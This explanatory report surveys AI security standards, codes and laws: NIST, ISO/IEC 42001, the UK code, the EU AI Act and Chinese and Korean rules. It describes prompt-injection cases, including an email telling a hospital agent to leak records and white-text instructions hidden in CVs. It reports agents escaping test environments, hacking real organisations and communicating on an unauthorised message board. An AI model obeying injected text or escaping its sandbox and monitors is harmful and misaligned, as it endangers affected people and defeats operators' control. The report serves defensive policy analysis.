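Setting required levels of performance would need more research first. NIST has sorted possible topics for standards by how ready they are. It considers terminology and testing methods ready, but says that testing datasets and conformity assessment need more scientific work, and that explainability (the ability to say why a model gave a certain output) needs even more.

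### The dispute over speed, cost and influence

Good evidence supports the complaint that standards are slow. In a keynote at an ANSI conference, Schlenoff, who holds a standards post in a professional society for robotics, dated the arrival of AI agents to 2024 and 2025. As of February 2026, his timeline showed no consensus standards for them. A committee that started work on agents at the beginning of 2025 and chose the 24-month track would not have finished by now. NIST also says that AI standards trail the technology. Voting explains only part of the delay, since NIST's framework took 18 months without any votes.

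Small firms also find it harder than large ones to spare staff for standards committees. If a company with 20 employees lends an engineer to a committee for one day a week over two years, it gives up about 100 working days. A company with 20,000 employees can send several engineers and a lawyer. ISO's guidance on project management acknowledges that time and money are a challenge for experts, but it recommends earlier planning, which does not cover the cost of their time.

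It is harder to establish how far large firms dominate the results. They have no votes of their own in SC 42, but they can pay for the people who write the text and can lobby the national bodies that vote. ISO's membership figures for the committee count countries, not the experts' employers, so they do not show how many experts work for large firms. In the US, NIST's stated policy is to champion an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary" approach, and its list of ways to take part in AI standards includes helping to "form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". Governments compete for influence too. The AI Action Plan told American officials to use their position in international bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence.

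The case for consensus is that voluntary rules work only if people use them. Companies that helped to write a standard know it is feasible, and countries that voted for it have less reason to set different requirements for imports. A shared standard can help small firms most. A company with ten employees can afford to design and test for one set of requirements, but perhaps not for six. The EU's harmonised standards follow the same reasoning, letting a company use a single document across the bloc. But governments can also write technical standards that shut foreign products out.

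Both sides could be right, since slow negotiation may produce standards that more people accept, but those standards may still arrive too late or require too little. Researchers would have to measure what happens after publication to find out.

### Judging whether a standard achieves anything

In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (GCR 26-069), the economist Julia Lane (2026) proposes a method borrowed from the evaluation of social programmes. The evaluator first sets out a "theory of change", an account of each step by which a standard is supposed to lead to its goals, and then collects data on every step.

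| Step | What it covers | Examples of useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, existing research, the standards body's facilities | Hours worked, and who took part |
| Activities | Drafting, consultation and voting | Length of each stage, and comments received |
| Outputs | The published standard | Date and content |
| Outcomes | Adoption, and a working system of conformity assessment | Downloads, citations, surveys, numbers of accredited laboratories and certified products |
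| Goals | Faster innovation, lower costs, trustworthy AI | Error rates and costs, before and after, for adopters and a comparison group |

A standards body controls only the first three steps. Lane treats adoption as the main outcome, because a standard that nobody uses has no effect. When adoption is low, the data should help show whether the standard was too complex, came too late or was unknown to its intended users.

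The hardest part of measuring a standard's effect is estimating what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. Imagine a new standard for testing models that find tumours in medical scans. Before it appears, models from the companies that later adopt it find 80 of every 100 tumours on unfamiliar scanners, and a year afterwards they find 88. Over the same year, models from companies that did not adopt it improve from 76 to 81, perhaps because better training methods became available to everyone. The adopters' models improved by eight tumours per 100 and the others by five, so the standard's estimated effect is three more tumours found per 100. Economists call this calculation difference in differences.

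Even the three points are reliable only if both groups would have improved equally without the standard. Lane warns that companies choose whether to take part in standards work, and those that do may differ from the rest. Careful companies might have improved faster anyway. A product may also follow several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. A result from hospitals may not hold in banking. Lane therefore recommends collecting data from both adopters and non-adopters before a standard comes into use, but accepts that some cases will have too few examples for any evaluation.

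Such studies take money and time. Lane cites a proposal to spend $5 million a year evaluating a national AI research facility with a planned budget of $2.6 billion over six years. In agricultural research, returns most often took 11 to 20 years to appear, though Lane thinks the pace of AI could bring useful results sooner.

Lane says that nobody has yet applied the proposed approach to AI standards or to standards in general, so it has produced no evidence about any AI standard. Lane also describes research on the effects of standards for emerging technologies as scarce or non-existent. Yet Lane later writes that consensus standards developed with their users "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", which is the defenders' main claim and the one the method is meant to test.

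After the report came out, NIST asked for comments and planned an online event, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. Lane told the outlet that people who just ask for standards will get a lot of them, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted". Adoption would be the easiest to measure first, for instance by counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. But to learn whether the standard makes AI more robust, an evaluator would also need test results from before and after certification for the models of certified and uncertified companies.

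## Security codes and controls for AI systems and agents

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its risks but lets it choose most of the remedies. A security baseline is more specific, combining a list of threats, controls against each threat, and evidence that the controls operate. British and American agencies have published or drafted several baselines for AI since 2025. These draw heavily on ordinary computer security and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

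### From threat to evidence

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in January 2026, divides the threats peculiar to AI agents into three groups. An attacker may feed the model hostile data during training or, as with prompt injection, during use. Somebody may have planted a backdoor in the model. Or the model may do harm without any tampering, for instance by pursuing its goal in a way the operator did not intend. The notice also gives examples of controls. A developer can make the model more resistant to injected instructions, an operator can restrict the agent's tools and data, and a person can approve consequential actions before the agent takes them.

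Restricting an agent's access is an application of least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. Computer scientists stated it in the 1970s. Suppose the hospital runs an agent that reads patients' emails and books their appointments, and an email arrives with a hidden instruction to send another patient's records to an outside address. The hospital could get from the principle to evidence in these steps:

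1. It adopts a requirement. Under the UK's code of practice for AI security, an AI system should have only those permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and someone must assess the risk of granting them.
2. It selects a control. The one called AC-6 in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, limits access to what assigned tasks require. It covers people and also "processes acting on behalf of users", which is a fair description of an agent.
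3. It configures the system. The agent gets its own account, which can read one mailbox and change the appointments calendar. The account cannot open patient records.
4. It keeps records, including the approved list of permissions, the name of the approver, a log of refused requests and notes of each periodic review.
5. An assessor checks. NIST's companion guide to the catalogue provides three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing. Here the assessor would compare the approved permissions with the account's actual ones, ask an administrator how changes get approved, and tell the agent to open a patient's record to see whether the system refuses.

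Comparing the hospital's policy with the agent's actual settings matters most. If an engineer gave the agent access to patient records in March to fix a fault and forgot to withdraw it, an assessor who read only the policy would pass a control that had not worked for months.

This control operates outside the model, so it still protects the records when the agent follows an injected instruction. This matters because some prompts will probably get past the model's guardrails. But least privilege does not stop an attacker from misusing the access that the agent needs. For example, an attacker could use the same email to make the agent cancel every appointment next week. The hospital would need a second control, such as requiring a person's approval for more than five cancellations in an hour.

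### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code has 13 principles, arranged by phase of a system's life:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Raise staff awareness of threats; design for security as well as performance; evaluate threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility |
| Development | Identify and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate |
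| Deployment | Communicate with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Provide security updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

The code places most duties on developers, who build or adapt a model or system, and on system operators, who put it to use. It places others on data custodians, who control the data. The company that makes the scan model is a developer, while the hospital is an operator and probably also a custodian of its patients' scans. A bank that builds a model for its own staff is both developer and operator. The code also covers what these organisations owe to end-users and to "affected entities", the people and systems that the AI affects only indirectly.

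The code distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires developers to test a system's security before release, but only recommends using independent testers. A company could therefore meet every testing requirement without letting an outsider test its model.

The government wrote the code partly as a basis for an international standard, and took it to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies from around the world. In April 2025 ETSI published a version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which needed approval only from ETSI's own committee. It then put a revised text to a vote of Europe's national standards bodies, and announced the resulting European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. National bodies must adopt European standards and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

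The UK's national code became a European standard in about a year, whereas ISO's fastest track allows 18 months. ETSI started with a finished text on which the UK had already consulted, and NIST hopes its zero drafts will serve much the same purpose. The content probably also helped, because the 13 principles mostly describe good practice that security specialists already accept and set no required level of performance. ETSI did not write EN 304 223 as a harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of compliance with the Act's cybersecurity duty.

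### NIST's overlays, profile and agent initiative

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements, and US federal agencies have to use it. Few were written with AI in mind, so NIST is preparing overlays, each of which selects the controls that matter for one kind of use and explains how to apply them. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, one each for using generative AI, using or fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The overlay for predictive AI was the first to take shape, and NIST released an annotated outline of it in January 2026. The overlays for agents, which are arguably needed more, were to follow.

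The Cyber AI Profile is for people who manage security programmes rather than configure systems. It prioritises the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which any organisation should aim for, according to whether an organisation is protecting its AI systems, using AI for defence, or facing attackers who use AI. NIST issued a preliminary draft in December 2025 and was still working on the final version in May 2026.

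NIST has also begun to examine the security of the data centres that AI runs on. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) announced the first public draft of SP 800-239 on 27 July, with comments open until 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres, including their hardware, software and storage, to find threats that existing guidance misses. It outlines possible solutions but is mainly an analysis of threats and gaps.

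On 17 February 2026, NIST announced a wider programme for agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems* (Collins, 2026) lists three aims: to promote industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, to support open-source protocols for agents, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. CAISSI, then called CAISI, runs the initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and other federal partners. Identity matters because access controls depend on the system's ability to tell which agent is making a request and on whose behalf.

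The initiative opened with two consultations: the January notice on agent security, open until 9 March, and a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, open until 2 April. NIST promised research and guidance in the following months. The initiative is a programme of work, so companies cannot comply with it or be certified under it. Its emphasis on industry-led standards matches what the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, requested in November 2025. According to Collins, the council also warned in its paper that capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks and set off a chain of errors in automated work.

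### The October 2026 practices on incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have occurred that summer. This is a guess, but nobody could give a count, which suggests that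 monitoring was poor.

On 16 October three US bodies responded with ten voluntary practices: CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) divides them into five stages:

- Prepare: design technical controls, and make sure that staff and the organisation are ready to respond.
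- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and validate and secure the monitoring systems.
- Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down undesired activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

The practices concern what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or safeguards. The incident need not affect an outsider or involve hacking. For example, an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment. If an attacker hijacks the agent by prompt injection, its actions count as instructed, so this is not a control incident. Another category covers near misses, in which the agent's actions did not compromise the operator's limits or safeguards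 but easily could have.

In its press release, NSA (2026) described the scope more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent. A hijacked agent would fit that description. Two companies could therefore count the same event differently, which will matter if anyone compiles statistics. The NSA also urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, although the document is mainly for those that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

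Least privilege is the first technical control on the agencies' list. They link it to an outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework on managing access permissions, so a company that already keeps evidence for the framework can reuse that evidence. The guidance is aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, according to Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. Least privilege is harder to apply here than in the hospital, because a developer that wants to measure an agent's hacking ability has to give it hacking tools. The limits must then apply to where the agent can use those tools. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network connections where possible, a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic, and disposable computing infrastructure. They also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses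 in the test environment.

Detection is difficult at scale. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because of the volume of data. If a developer ran 1,000 agents that each took 500 actions a day, and a person needed ten seconds to check each action, checking them all would take about 174 people working eight-hour days. The guidance cautions against relying solely on AI monitors, Johnson reports, and experts favour a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI. People would probably review only the small share of actions that software flags, so the quality of the flagging is critical, which is a good reason to have a separate practice on validating the monitors.

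The practices also assign work to people outside the engineering team. Senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them of the risks. Companies should run drills, define in advance how to score an incident's severity, and work with independent external auditors. On external auditing, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies do not hire established incident response firms.

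### Notification and the people affected

The practices do not require developers to notify anyone. The closest thing to a general US duty to report cyber incidents is a rule that CISA has been preparing under a 2022 law. It would give critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule missed that September date and was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. The rule will place the duty on the company that suffers the incident. If an agent breaks into a power company, the power company will have to report it, but the agent's developer, which may know far more about what happened, will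 not have to unless the rule covers it too.

Parnes (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does list coordinating with affected parties among its ten practices, and it advises developers to set up a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. But it is written for developers and users of agents, and it gives victims no right to be told about an incident, see the evidence or recover their costs. The complaint therefore seems fair as a description of the limits of voluntary guidance, but less fair as a criticism of what the agencies chose to include.

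The UK code has a similar gap. It recommends that developers and operators help both users and affected entities contain an incident. It also recommends that they agree the process in contracts with users, but a company that an agent breaks into by chance has no such contract.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for AI to be included in existing incident response doctrine in the public and private sectors, and assigned NIST to lead the work on standards and response frameworks. Raunak and Cihon (2026) described this mandate in *AI Incident Management* at a workshop on 14 May, which more than 400 people attended. NIST published the workshop's findings as IR 8621, which covers attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunctions and uninstructed actions. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the NIST bulletin that announced the report on 2 November, says future work includes updating SP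 800-61, the agency's general guide to incident response, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Until those responsibilities are clear, a hospital whose booking agent goes wrong may not know whether the evidence it needs is in its own logs or the developer's.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 12 October 2026, argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. The institute wants to help the industry establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements.

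### Adoption and results

Little is known about how many organisations follow any of these documents. In January 2026 NIST asked respondents how widely agent developers and deployers had adopted the relevant security guidelines and what stood in their way, so the agency evidently had no good figures. Companies do not have to register their use of the UK code. The available evidence on incident plans is one lawyer's impression. Hengesbaugh (2026), who heads a large firm's data and cyber practice, writes in *Thought for the week* that not many organisations have updated their plans to deal with AI, although an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, had already published a framework for doing so.

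Experts told CyberScoop that the test environments involved in the summer's escapes, at some of the most advanced AI developers, had lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring of what the models could reach. Least privilege and network monitoring were standard advice long before 2026, so the companies' main problem was probably that they didn't apply known controls, and a new document listing those controls will help only if companies act on it.

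No published study appears to show whether adopters of the AI codes suffer fewer incidents. The nearest evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic computer security. The UK government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. However, these organisations may have been more careful to begin with, and the scheme is designed for common cyber attacks rather than attacks specific to AI systems.

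Counting reported incidents could make a good code look harmful, because better monitoring detects more incidents. Suppose companies that adopt the October practices have 10 control incidents in a year and detect 8, while a similar group of companies has 20 and detects 5. The adopters would report more incidents despite having half as many. A fairer test would have one outside team try to defeat both groups' controls in the same ways and count how often it succeeds.

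## How law and public purchasing give standards force

Companies can ignore a voluntary standard unless a law or contract refers to it. The EU has made the strongest link, by treating companies that follow certain standards as having met certain legal duties. Some American states shield companies that follow NIST's framework from liability, and federal agencies can test a product before they buy it. China uses the tests in a national standard to help decide which AI services may launch publicly. These arrangements give companies stronger reasons to follow a standard, which makes it more important who writes it.

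### How the European mechanism works

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated essential requirements in general terms and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission explained how it applies this approach to AI in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The process has six steps:

1. Legislators set a duty. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it up throughout its life.
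2. The Commission asks European standards bodies for standards that explain how to meet the duty. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC.
3. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the drafts. Those for AI sit on a joint committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, without a vote.
4. As at ISO, national bodies put each draft out for enquiry, and a formal vote of the members normally follows.
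5. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A company that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must start from the assumption that its system meets the legal requirements.

The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* states that the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements the standard covers. An authority can also rebut the presumption by showing that a particular system doesn't meet those requirements. The standard is voluntary, but a company that chooses its own methods must show that they satisfy the law, and it can't be sure in advance that an authority will agree.

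Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It puts attacks under cybersecurity, including data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A company therefore needs standards on both robustness and cybersecurity to cover accidents and attacks.

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the maker's competence or resources. A text like the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which leaves the threshold to the assessor, might allow too much choice.

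### A CV-screening system from Article 15 to the CE mark

Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A company that sells software to sort applicants' CVs into "interview" and "reject" must therefore meet the full set of requirements. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, listed these in 2024: risk management, data quality, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight and the three requirements in Article 15.

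To measure accuracy, the company tests the software on 2,000 old CVs that a panel of recruiters has already sorted. The software agrees with the panel on 1,800 of them, or 90%. Article 15 requires the company to state in the instructions for use the accuracy and how it was measured.

To test robustness, the company puts the same CVs into a two-column layout, and agreement falls to 1,620, or 81%. The company then adds a step that converts every CV to plain text, and agreement recovers to 1,760, or 88%.

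For cybersecurity, the company tests whether applicants could get recommended by hiding an instruction to the model in white text. It strips out invisible text and tries 200 doctored CVs, six of which still wrongly lead to an interview.

Article 15 doesn't specify whether 88% is enough or whether six successful attacks are too many. A cited standard could set out how to run these tests and perhaps what result to require. Without one, the company has to make its own case in the technical file. This file describes the system's design and training data, reports the tests, and lists the harmonised standards the company applied or, if it applied none, the solutions it used instead. Article 17 also requires the company to have a quality management system, which covers, for example, who tests new versions and who handles complaints.

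For Annex III systems other than biometric ones, the Act then lets the company assess itself through internal control, which means checking its own quality system and technical file. It can do this whether or not any standards exist. The company signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark (digitally, for software), registers the system in an EU database and starts selling. No outsider has to see the test results before sales begin, though authorities can demand the file later. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

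A company that sells face recognition has more to gain from standards. It may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or their official substitute. Otherwise, it must pay a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has designated. The hospital's scan model is a medical device, so its maker would instead follow the assessment procedure in medical device law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For most diagnostic software, that procedure involves a notified body.

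### Which standards exist

As of December 2026, the Official Journal has cited one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing reported that the other requested standards were still in development in December.

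| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Originally prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | A national comment period closed in January 2026; later status unclear |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development in July 2026 |
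| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | 10 | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging; transparency; human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development in July 2026 |

The CV company can therefore get a legal presumption that its quality management meets the requirements, but no such presumption for the accuracy, robustness or security of its software.

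The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is fairly far along and went to members in May. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page describes the draft's scope as measures to prevent, detect and respond to the attacks that Article 15 names. The draft is also meant to provide objective criteria, which the company would need to decide whether six failures in 200 is acceptable.

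The robustness draft is harder to trace. *prSRPS EN 18229-2*, the project page of the Serbian standards body ISS, lists accuracy and robustness as the subject of part 2 of the trustworthiness standard, with comments in Serbia closing on 6 January 2026. By July, part 2 was about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, names 17 of the committee's 35 projects then under way, and none of those 17 is a general standard on accuracy and robustness. The work may continue among the other 18. A narrower draft, prEN 18281, covers measuring the accuracy of computer vision, so it would not help with CVs.

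Outsiders can't easily find out more because ongoing projects are confidential. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to inform the public about the committee, directs readers with detailed questions to their national standards body.

### Why the standards are late

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. It revised the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, but they missed both dates. They had started work before the AI Act was final, since it was published only in July 2024.

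About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, two months before the original deadline. According to the European Commission, the main faults were in the detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

The Commission judged an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the CV software unfairly rejected older applicants, a company could regard this as a small risk to its own business, but under the Act it would count as a risk to the applicants.

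In slides prepared for the Council of the EU in 2025, JTC 21 asked national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. These requests suggest difficulties inside the committee. The Act drew in many people who had never written a standard, which broadened participation but probably slowed the work.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. If a draft does well in the enquiry, they publish it without a formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves months, but a company that builds its procedures around the first version may soon have to change them.

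### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The legislators gave the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. The new dates are:

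- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), to citation. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be cited around May 2027, about seven months before the Annex III rules apply. A new draft on robustness would have to enter enquiry about now to be cited in time. This projection is based only on EN 18286, which had the advantage of covering a subject that management experts already knew well.

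Under a further concession, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The CV company could release its software in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Software companies usually update their products sooner than that, but the rule gives them a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make a system more robust.

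Other changes reduce the work of compliance. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form for the technical file. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting those of Article 15, on conditions set out in the Cyber Resilience Act. For companies covered by that law, this could make up for a late cybersecurity standard, but it does not help with Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

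Legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems. Postponement does not address that objection, but the standards bodies needed time, so the delay addresses at least one real problem. Whether the delay was long enough depends largely on the robustness standard.

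### Common specifications and the code of practice

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following the standards. A provider that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

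CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, but as of February 2026 the European Commission had no plans to write common specifications. It preferred to help their committee finish the standards and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Commission officials writing common specifications would face the same technical problem as the committee, probably with fewer experts. Guidance is quicker to produce, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

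For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU started with a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most capable models, those that pose a systemic risk. Most leading Western developers signed the code, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

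A developer can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, but the code does not give a presumption of conformity. In the Omnibus, the EU's legislators described such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to give them general validity by a formal act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models, so nothing with greater legal effect was in preparation. The code still serves much of the purpose of a standard, because a developer that follows it knows what the AI Office will look for.

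The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) still needs interpreting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers just one of its commitments, which requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the management works. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report analyses the commitment's wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and supplies a checklist, but neither the report nor the commitment measures how well a model resists attack.

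### American safe harbours and public purchasing

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and the executive order of June 2026 on early access to models is voluntary. Some states have instead written NIST's framework into their laws as a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that follow the framework.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies a legal incentive to follow recognised standards. The law bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a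 similar defence to companies that found and cured a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The state postponed the law in 2025.

The Texan protection is narrower than the European presumption because it becomes relevant only after something has gone wrong. It also gives companies a reason to look for faults, which is sensible because a company with no protection might prefer not to know about them. But NIST's framework sets no threshold for compliance, so a defendant would have to prove "substantial compliance" from its records of policies and tests. A court could find it hard to decide how much of the framework, which has 72 subcategories, a company must follow to comply substantially.

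Both states referred to the latest version of NIST's documents, so when NIST revises its framework, it also changes what companies must do to be protected, without a vote in either legislature. Borrowing a federal guideline saves a state a lot of work, but the state gives up some control over its own law. For example, the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, while Colorado's law was written to prevent discrimination by algorithms.

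A government can give a standard force without a new law by writing it into its contracts. Cloud companies that want to sell to US federal agencies already have to meet a selection of the controls in NIST's SP 800-53, through an authorisation programme called FedRAMP. Since a company usually sells much the same service to everyone, private customers benefit too.

In 2026 CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. NIST announced that the agreement would support evaluation during procurement for USAi, the GSA's platform on which federal agencies try out and use AI models. A poor test result can therefore affect a sale, but only if the GSA acts on it, because the testing centre has no power to exclude a product.

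Governments can also use purchasing requirements for other purposes. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Neither principle has an established method of measurement, and meeting them would not show that a model could withstand prompt injection.

### China's pass marks and South Korea's preference

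China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document explaining what the assessment should involve. A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. Although "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, a company that wants to register a public chatbot has little choice but to follow it.

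The 2024 document tells the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sets these thresholds:

- On at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- On at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
- On at least 300 questions that it ought to answer, it must refuse no more than 5%.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is good design because it stops a model from passing by refusing everything. Providers also know exactly what they have to achieve, which is not yet true under any European or American document. But the tests mainly measure whether answers are acceptable to the Chinese state. The risks covered include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also content that violates "core socialist values". The tests are also a weak guide to robustness, partly because the provider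 compiles the question bank itself. A model can also give acceptable answers to 95% of ordinary questions while a determined user gets round its restrictions every time.

China makes some standards compulsory. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content according to the mandatory standard GB 45438.

South Korea encourages AI certification but does not require it. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires providers of "high-impact" AI, including systems used in hiring, to manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. The government can support voluntary verification and certification, which these providers are supposed to try to obtain in advance. Public bodies that use high-impact AI must give priority to verified or certified products.

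The maximum fine under the Korean law is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a CV-screening company, preference in public contracts could easily be worth more than avoiding the fine. A certificate's value will depend on what certifiers measure.

### Legal certainty or private lawmaking

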